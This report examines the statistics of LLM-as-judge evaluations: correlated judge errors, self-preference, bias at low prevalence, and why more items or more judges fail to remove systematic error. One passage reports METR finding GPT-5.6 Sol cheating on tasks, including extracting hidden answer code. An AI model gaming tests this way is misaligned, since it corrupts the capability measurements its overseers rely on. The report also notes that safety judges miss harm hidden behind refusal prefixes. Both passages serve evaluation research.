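A judge that grades against its own answer will pass any wrong answer that matches it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They compared each pair of models within two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

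When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone. But the overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

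Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. This follows from what the judge gets wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share where both are wrong with the same answer − share where only the tested model is right.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 questions right, all of them among those 80. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and scores the weaker model at 72%. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. It loses credit for the 10 questions on which only it is right and gains 6 for shared mistakes, so it scores 86%. The judge's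 scores therefore show a gap of 14 points between the two models, when the true gap is 30.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, a judge of this kind would make a weak model look more capable than it is, and a model that knows more than the judge look less capable. The second error is probably more serious for safety. A good rubric should reduce both errors, because experts can write the correct steps into it, so the judge relies less on its own knowledge. Both errors can still occur in any part of a long answer that the rubric doesn't cover.

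### Judges that grade their own family

Some of the judges in that study greatly overstated the accuracy of other models from their own company. Shared mistakes explain part of this, but judges also favour their own outputs when there is no answer key. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which.

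A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. The researchers therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted when the judges had no rubric, and weakened slightly when they were told who had written each answer. The preference was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients. Because the comparison was with other models' rankings rather than a doctor's, the result shows that models rate their own work unusually highly, but not that the other models' rankings were right.

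In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a firmer standard, with tasks where a program can check each requirement, such as whether code passes a test. They asked judges for a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement, then measured how often a judge wrongly passed failed requirements in its own responses and in those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement in its own response as in an unrelated model's. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, GPT-5 must have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures.

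GPT-5's failures might simply be harder to spot. Among code of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and it was zero in the easiest group. The bias also varied widely between judges, and on an instruction-following benchmark it was statistically significant for only two of the twelve.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher out of 100 than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored its own answers nearly 11 points higher. The Llama judges showed no such preference.

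The problem may remain when the judge is a different model from the same company. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts for concerning behaviour. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that never grade their own outputs, notes that a raw difference in scores can reflect both a preference for related models and a real difference in quality. An evaluator needs an independent measure of quality to tell the two apart. None of these experiments graded harmfulness, so the size of the effect on safety verdicts is uncertain.

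### Why comparisons are most at risk

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact harmful rate than about whether a new model is safer than an old one, or whether a defence worked. It is tempting to think that a judge's errors cancel out in such a comparison, and they partly do if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and prevalence p, the share of responses that the judge flags is

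f + (s − f)p.

If s and f are the same for both systems, the false alarms in the first term cancel, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f. For the standing judge, that factor is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Suppose one system's true harmful rate is 2% and another's is 4%. The judge flags 6.7% and 8.4%, so the measured difference is 1.7 points instead of 2. The order is right and the difference is only slightly too small, but the ratio is much less reliable, because the second system's true rate is twice the first's while its measured rate is only about a quarter higher.

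The result can be badly wrong if the judge's error rates differ between systems. In the table, system A is the one from the standing example. System B is equally harmful, but its refusals include long explanations that discuss the dangerous topic, which raises the judge's false positive rate to 8%. System C writes in the same style as B but is half as harmful. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for all three, and each system gives 10,000 responses.

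| System | True harmful rate | False positive rate | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 6.7% |
| B | 2% | 8% | 180 | 784 | 9.6% |
| C | 1% | 8% | 90 | 792 | 8.8% |

B appears 2.9 points more harmful than A, although the two are equally harmful. The usual margin of error for this comparison is about ±0.8 points, so an evaluator would report a clear difference. C is the safest of the three, but the judge rates A as safer.

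A gap in false positive rates distorts the reported rate so much here because almost all the responses are harmless. Three extra false alarms per hundred harmless responses add nearly three percentage points to the reported rate. A gap in sensitivity affects only the 2% of responses that are harmful, so a drop from 90% to 70% would lower the reported rate by 0.4 points.

A judge's sensitivity to correct answers matters much more in capability tests, where many answers are correct. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version of a product raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version than one from the old version, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

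Differences this large do occur. In the study of agents with memory, the judge's false positive rate was 12 points higher on responses that used the memory, four times the gap between A and B. The rate at which a judge misses harm can vary just as much. When Zhou and colleagues put a short refusal in front of harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini had previously caught, it wrongly passed 39% of the replies from Vicuna-13B but only 8% of those from GPT-4. If two models both tended to apologise before complying, the judge would therefore miss more of one model's harmful responses than the other's.

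An evaluator who checks the judge on one system and assumes the same error rates apply to another will miss such a gap. Schultzberg recommends having humans label samples from both systems, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against known answers.

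## Why does grading more items not remove a judge's error?

Grading more items reduces the chance of an unusual sample, but it doesn't change how often the judge misses a harmful response or flags a harmless one. As the sample grows, the share of flagged responses therefore approaches a value that depends on the judge's error rates as well as on the tested model.

### What the flagged rate measures

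A judge flags two kinds of response: harmful ones that it catches and harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the correct flags make up p × s of all responses and the false alarms make up (1 − p) × f. Adding them gives the earlier formula, f + (s − f)p, in a form that keeps the two parts separate:

flagged rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

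*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It also gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer, which reports 100% accuracy for any model, however many answers it grades.

For the standing judge, correct flags make up 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of all responses and false alarms make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. The reported rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. With 10,000 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.067 × 0.933 / 10,000), or 0.25 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 6.2% to 7.2%. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes, assuming the flagged share equals its expected value each time.

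| Items graded | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 points | 1.8% to 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.79 points | 5.2% to 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 points | 6.2% to 7.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.08 points | 6.5% to 6.9% |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval wide enough to contain the true rate. Larger samples narrow the interval around the wrong figure, which makes the evaluator more confident in it.

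The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. At 10,000 items the bias is 4.7 points and the standard error is 0.25, so chance contributes less than 0.3% of the expected squared error, and a million more verdicts would reduce only that part.

### When the two kinds of error cancel

The same judge gives a much closer estimate of the harmful response rate on a set with more harmful responses. At 30% prevalence, its estimate is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%, only half a point too high. False alarms add 3.5 points and misses subtract 3.0, so they nearly cancel. At the 2% prevalence in the standing example, false alarms add 4.9 points and misses subtract only 0.2. Yet the judge gets a larger share of individual responses wrong at 30% prevalence (6.5%) than at 2% (5.1%).

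Lee and colleagues derive the prevalence at which a judge's false alarms and misses cancel exactly. In this report's notation it is f / (f + 1 − s), which is one third for the standing judge. The judge overstates the harmful rate when prevalence is below that point and understates it when prevalence is above. At 60% prevalence, for example, it would report 56%.

This can mislead an evaluator who validates a judge by comparing totals. Suppose people label about a third of a set of jailbreak responses as harmful, and the judge flags almost the same number. The evaluator then uses the judge on responses to ordinary requests, where harm is rare, and most of the responses it flags are harmless.

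The factor s − f, by which the judge shrinks real differences between models, is called Youden's J. It is 0.85 for the standing judge but can be far lower. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two small models' answers to biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. J was 0.382 for the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.094 for those from Gemma 3 12B. If J stayed at 0.094, a ten-point improvement in Gemma's true accuracy would raise its judged accuracy by less than one point. The 95% interval for that J also included zero, so the verdicts may have carried no information about which of Gemma's answers were right. Grading more answers with a J that low would make the estimate of Gemma's judged accuracy more precise, but judged accuracy would still hardly depend on true accuracy.

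Grading more items is more useful when the evaluator only wants to detect a change and the judge's errors stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared two small open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots cancel in such a comparison if they are the same both times, unless the whole change falls within them. Fine-tuning can make the blind spots differ between the two measurements by changing how a model words its refusals.

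### A limit on the effective sample size

The design effect gives another way to see why extra items stop helping. Suppose the judge's errors on any two items in the evaluation have a correlation of r, whether or not the items come from the same template. The effective sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into

1 / [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.02 therefore limits the effective sample size to 50. At that correlation, a hundred items give as much information as about 34 independent ones, a thousand as much as 47.7 and ten thousand as much as 49.8. Increasing the sample from a thousand items to ten thousand adds only about as much information as two independent items.

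*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human preference ratings, rearranges the formula to show that an evaluator needs m(1 − r) / (1 − mr) items for an effective sample of m. When r is 0.02, an effective sample of 40 requires 196 items, 45 requires 441 and 49 requires 2,401, but no number of items is enough to reach 50. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* gives the same limit for repeated verdicts on a single item.

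A correlation between all the items can come from the choice of judge and rubric, since every item shares them. Suppose an evaluator could reasonably have chosen any of many combinations, with error rates that average 5% and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Before the evaluator chooses, the errors on any two items have a correlation equal to the variance of those rates divided by the variance of a single error:

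0.03² / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02.

So a correlation of 0.02 corresponds to combinations whose error rates typically range from about 2% to 8%. Once the evaluator has chosen one, the difference between its error rate and the average becomes a fixed bias in every result. In this case, correlation and bias are the same problem, described before and after the choice. The evaluator can't estimate r from the chosen combination's verdicts alone, because they don't show how the others would have erred.

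Correlation within templates is less restrictive, because the evaluator can write new templates. In the earlier example with 100 templates, ten items each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 items gave as much information as about 270 independent items. Adding more items to the same templates could not raise that number above about 333. Writing another 100 templates with ten items each would double the 270 to 540.

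### What clustered standard errors leave out

The usual remedy for related items is the clustered standard error, which Miller brought into model evaluation from the social sciences. The calculation starts from the ordinary squared standard error. For every pair of different items in the same group, it multiplies one item's distance from the overall average by the other's. It then adds up the products, divides by n² and adds the result to the squared standard error:

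SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (score i − average)(score j − average).

If the items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the margin of error widens. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the margin stays about the same. If all the items in a group get the same score, each group counts as a single observation.

But every distance in the formula is measured from the average of the observed scores. A bias common to all groups shifts the scores and their average by the same amount, so the distances don't change. In the running example, the calculation uses the distance of each template's flagged rate from 6.7% and doesn't use the true rate of 2%. A design effect of 3.7 would widen the interval to between 5.8% and 7.6%. The design effect would have to reach about 92 before the interval included 2%.

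This is acceptable when a program checks answers against a reliable key, but as Lee and colleagues point out, an AI judge can't guarantee true scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a Python library that turns a table of item scores into clustered intervals and significance tests. An evaluator can load a judge's verdicts as the scores, but the library also has no term for the chance that a verdict is wrong.

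Psychologists have statistics that check an exam's reliability without an answer key. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether these statistics can reveal problems in the pattern of an AI judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each of ten listed points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. This leniency raised the average score by almost half a point out of ten.

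The reliability statistic, KR-20, did not reveal the judge's error. It measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, and it was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Zhu warns that this similarity is partly a coincidence, since the same errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470. Even so, KR-20 can't isolate the judge's contribution, because the judge and prompt are the same throughout the data. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. By comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, Zhu found that five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

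### Disagreement that has no item count

Zhu concludes that an evaluator needs either correct labels or more than one judge or prompt. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used nine judges and collected about 350,000 judgments. The judges scored answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems scored very differently on it. The public benchmarks were used to test 42 systems, each combining one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations.

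Anand treats each score as an overall average plus several separate effects. Some systems write better answers, some items are harder, and some judges are stricter. There are also interactions, which arise when an effect depends on the combination. One system may do unusually well on coding items, for example, and one judge may be unusually generous to a system whose style it favours. When all the systems face the same items and judges, the general difficulty of the items and the general strictness of the judges cancel out of any comparison. With I items, J judges and R runs, the remaining error variance of a system's score is

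V(system × item)/I + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × item × judge)/(IJ) + V(residual)/(IJR).

Adding items shrinks every term except V(system × judge)/J, which doesn't depend on the number of items, I. If a judge scores one system too high, it does so across the whole set, so averaging over more items doesn't remove the error.

Anand measures reliability as the variance between systems divided by that variance plus the error variance. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. With one judge and unlimited items, the error variance falls to V(system × judge), so reliability can't rise above

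V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)].

If the systems' true quality had a variance of 3 and the judges' particular leanings had a variance of 2, the ceiling would be 3/5, or 0.6. That is what Anand found on the MT-Bench items with all nine judges. This derivation is standard in educational testing, as Anand acknowledges. The new part is the measurement of the ceilings, which depend heavily on which judges the calculation includes:

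| Items | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The six are current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. Anand considers the six the more realistic panel, and with them three of the four sets exceed 0.8. So a single good judge can be reliable enough for many comparisons, but a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers.

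The format of the question matters at least as much. Replacing Anand's generic main rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, items and judges. Judges who disagree about an answer's score mostly agree about which of two answers is better, and asking them for that comparison instead raised the ceiling to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). That experiment was small, with 11 systems and four judges, but the lower end of its interval is still above every other ceiling in the table.

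But pairwise judging reintroduces the order effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was only 7.0 points, so an evaluator who doesn't balance the order could mistake the order effect for progress. Most safety evaluations also grade each response on its own, so pairwise judging suits few of them.

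These ceilings shouldn't be applied directly to safety evaluations. Anand's items test general helpfulness and are scored from 0 to 5, whereas a safety verdict is often yes or no. The ceilings also apply only to comparisons between systems. When an evaluator checks whether a model's harmful rate is below a fixed limit, the judge's strictness doesn't cancel out, so the standing judge's full 4.7-point bias remains.

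Grades can also be highly reliable and still wrong. Anand checked this on SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and fifty items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before nine judges and fifty items. On the same data, single human raters disagreed about particular systems more than the AI judges did, relative to the real differences between systems. The ceiling therefore also applies to an evaluation with one human grader, though Anand cautions that this dated summarisation task probably makes AI judges look better than they are.

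### How much too narrow the usual margins are

An interval that accounts only for which items the evaluator drew does not cover uncertainty from the choice of judge. Anand found that such intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a larger gap. In tests on safety and on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also covered the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, so the margins of error that included both were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide.

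The safety test used AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges graded 141 responses from four recent models, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Messing estimated that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safe rate, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12.4%. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work, though the finding is not favorable to its benchmark.

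Messing also showed that larger samples can make an interval less trustworthy. Three judges each used five versions of the prompt to grade 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Messing took the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and prompt as the target. A 95% interval from a single combination should contain the target 95% of the time. It did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. The interval had narrowed around that one combination's average, as the standing example's interval narrows around 6.7%.

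An evaluator who deliberately chose the best judge can reasonably leave judge-to-judge variation out of the margin, but only if they know that judge's own error rates. Even the wider margin, which includes this variation, doesn't account for an error that all the judges share. Messing's target was an average of judges, so a shared error is part of the target, and Messing says that checking correctness requires outside labels. If the standing example's margin were 3.3 times as wide, the interval would run from 5.1% to 8.3% and still exclude the true 2%.

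Published papers often omit even the ordinary margin of error. Anand searched for papers that use AI judges, found 628 and sampled 320, of which 227 used a judge to compare systems. Of the 227, about 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of items, but only about 20% said whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Anand's estimates of the share that reported any uncertainty range from 46% to 67%. A language model did most of the work of recording what each paper reported, so the audit is itself a model-graded evaluation. Anand had a person code 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 88% of entries, with a kappa of 0.73.

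### Estimating the judge's effect alongside the main result

Wider margins don't move an estimate that is in the wrong place. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose measuring the judge's lean in the same regression that answers the evaluation's main question. People and the judge grade the same responses, and each grade becomes a row of data that records who gave it and which system wrote the response. For two systems, the basic model is

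tendency towards a high grade = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × system.

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, so the gap between them is 2 × b₁. The system variable works the same way, so 2 × b₂ is the gap between the two systems after allowing for who graded them. A further function converts the tendency into the probability of each possible grade. The same approach can therefore handle yes-or-no verdicts, 1–10 scores and counts of mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect with a probability attached.

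Evaluators can add terms to test for other suspected effects. A term for each pairing of grader and system shows whether an AI grader favours its own company's system. A term for each item shows which items are hard, and a term for response length shows whether graders reward longer responses.

The regression can also help explain why graders disagree, which an agreement score cannot do. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, came out below zero. The regression showed that the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the AI judges. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers subtracted each grader's estimated tendency to score high or low. Most of the disagreement was therefore a consistent difference in scoring, which an evaluator can correct for far more easily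 than erratic grading.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect rather than how large these effects are in practice. Without human grades, the method can show that one judge is stricter than another but not which is closer to the truth. Grading more items helps if people grade them too, because each item with both kinds of grade makes the estimate of the judge's lean more precise.

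When harms are rare and verdicts are yes-or-no, the regression in this framework can suggest that a judge treats two systems differently even though its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for both. Suppose two systems have true harmful rates of 2% and 4%, for which the standing judge reports 6.7% and 8.4%. The regression works with odds, the number of flagged responses divided by the number of unflagged ones. Compared with a perfect grader, the judge multiplies the odds of a flag by 3.5 for the safer system and by 2.2 for the other. These multipliers differ only because the systems' true harmful rates differ. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

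### One scoring rule, three results

A disputed scoring rule can change a result even more than a judge's mistakes can, and grading more items doesn't settle the dispute. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of new AI models, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

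GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
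|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for the standard rule excludes both other estimates because it leaves out the uncertainty about which rule METR should use. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but the three rules would still produce different estimates as long as the model kept cheating.

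Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The standard rule has a weakness too, because cheating that METR doesn't detect counts as a success and raises the time horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art.

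## Does asking the judge again, or asking more judges, help?

Grading more items doesn't remove a judge's systematic error, and collecting more verdicts on each item usually helps little. A judge run several times often repeats its own errors, and judges from different companies often make the same ones.

### Ten verdicts from the same judge

If repeated runs of a judge were independent, a majority vote would remove most of its random errors. Zhang and Martinez tested for this independence using VerifyBench, a public benchmark in which people have labelled whether a model's response agrees with a reference answer. They took 150 items from a split where half the responses are correct and 100 from a harder split where far fewer are. Seven open-weight judges, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, graded each item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. One was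 the benchmark's own prompt, one added a request for a difficulty rating, and one left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

The researchers measured the correlation between a judge's ten verdicts on the same item separately for correct and incorrect responses. Any competent judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, so its verdicts on an item would correlate even if its errors were independent. Measuring within each group removes this effect and leaves the judge's tendency to repeat the same error on the same items. On the balanced split, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of judge and prompt, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

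The table shows four of the judges using the benchmark's own prompt. The researchers measured the correlations from ten runs and used the design effect formula to calculate the effective number of verdicts for other numbers of runs.

| Judge | Correlation | 3 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
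| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Model size made no clear difference. The two most correlated judges with this prompt had 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. An evaluator who treated the ten verdicts as independent would calculate a standard error about 2.7 times too small (the median over both splits). *The Coin Flip Judge* found diminishing returns after about 20 runs, so the useful number of runs depends on how random the judge is.

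Zhang and Martinez also simulated a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A single verdict from this judge was right about 86% of the time. A majority vote over ten runs was right 99.6% of the time when the runs were independent, but 88.5% when the correlation between runs was 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the majority vote did no better than a single verdict.

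### Why unanimous runs look like accurate ones

Researchers also use repeated verdicts to estimate a judge's error rates without any expert labels. The usual tool is a latent class model, which treats the true label of each item as unknown and infers the error rates from how often the verdicts agree. In its simplest form, the judge flags every harmful item with probability s on each run and every harmless item with probability f, and all runs are independent. If p is the prevalence, the number of flags that an item gets in N runs follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

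(1 − p) × Binomial(N, f) + p × Binomial(N, s).

The evaluator then finds the values of p, s and f that best reproduce the observed counts.

This can fail if the standing judge gives each of the 10,000 responses the same verdict on all ten runs. The evaluator then sees 670 responses with ten flags and 9,330 with none. The binomial model fits these counts perfectly with a prevalence of 6.7%, a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. If the runs were independent, a judge with a false positive rate of 5% would have about a one in ten trillion chance of flagging a given harmless response on all ten. The model therefore classifies every response with ten flags as harmful, including the 490 false alarms.

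Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. Each item has its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The average probability is still s for harmful items and f for harmless ones, so the error rates mean the same as before. One extra parameter, the correlation ρ, controls how much the probabilities vary between items. When ρ is 0, all harmless items have the same probability and the model is equivalent to the binomial one. When ρ is close to 1, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a judge with a false positive rate of 5% flags roughly the same 5% of harmless items on every run. Estimating ρ takes more data, and the model generally needs at least five runs per item instead of three.

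For all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and split, the researchers used the human labels to check both models' estimates of the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect responses that a judge accepts. The binomial model's 95% intervals contained the true rate in none of the combinations, and the beta-binomial model's contained it in 31. The binomial model also underestimated the judge's total error (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

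The beta-binomial model's intervals contain the true value more often mainly because they are so wide. On the balanced split, they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the binomial model. An interval that wide mostly shows that the verdicts can't settle the question. Even these intervals were sometimes too narrow. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the prevalence contained the true value only 44% of the time. At a correlation of 1, a better model can't help, because the counts depend only on the overall flagged rate. This is the case in the standing example, where a prevalence of 6.7% with no errors and a prevalence of 2% with many errors predict the same counts.

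A few human labels helped far more. In three combinations where the judge was only slightly better than chance, labels on five to seven items cut the average error in the model's prevalence estimate from 29 points to 3. The researchers selected those items so that the share of correct responses nearly matched the share in the whole set. An evaluator couldn't do this in practice, so a random sample of that size would help less. The labels didn't improve the model's verdicts on individual items.

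These numbers come from small and mid-sized judges, one type of task and one randomness setting, and Zhang and Martinez don't claim that the correlations apply elsewhere.

### Repeatable verdicts from a biased judge

Evaluators sometimes cite a judge's consistency in repeating its verdicts as evidence that it is good. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. For 16 of the judges, they measured both test–retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself when asked again) and position bias. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time.

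Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, but its position bias was 19 percentage points. Position bias is how far the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the first answer is from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. Qwen 3 8B also had one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. Its kappa there was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a position bias of only 0.4 points.

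Only two of the 16 judges combined very high repeatability with a position bias above 10 points, so repeatable judges aren't usually this biased. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but they ran all the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so even a badly biased judge would mostly repeat its verdicts. Repetition works better when the evaluator changes whatever is causing the error, for example by swapping the order of the answers.

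### The case for a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early case for combining judges, replaced a single GPT-4 judge with a panel of three smaller models. The panel did consistently well, although no single judge was best in every setting. It also showed less bias towards its own members' outputs and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers tested only a few panels in three evaluation settings, and left mathematics and reasoning to later work.

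The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If nine judges with the standing judge's error rates graded the 10,000 responses and their errors were independent, the majority would miss less than 0.1% of harmful responses and flag about 0.003% of harmless ones. The panel would flag almost exactly the 200 harmful responses and report a harmful rate of 2.0%. Independent judges would therefore solve the problem without an expert, so it matters whether real judges are independent.

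### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three language datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Each of these questions had 100 human labels, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. The judges also answered 1,000 items from RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses.

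On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under the design effect formula, nine judges with this correlation provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The first five judges provide 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number of similar judges would provide no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if the judges voted independently. Kohli measured how often each judge confused each answer with another, separately for questions on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot, and then simulated the nine judges' votes independently at those rates.

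| Items | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell short of the prediction by 7 to 22 points and never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, dropping any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The safety classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also agreed on wrong verdicts.

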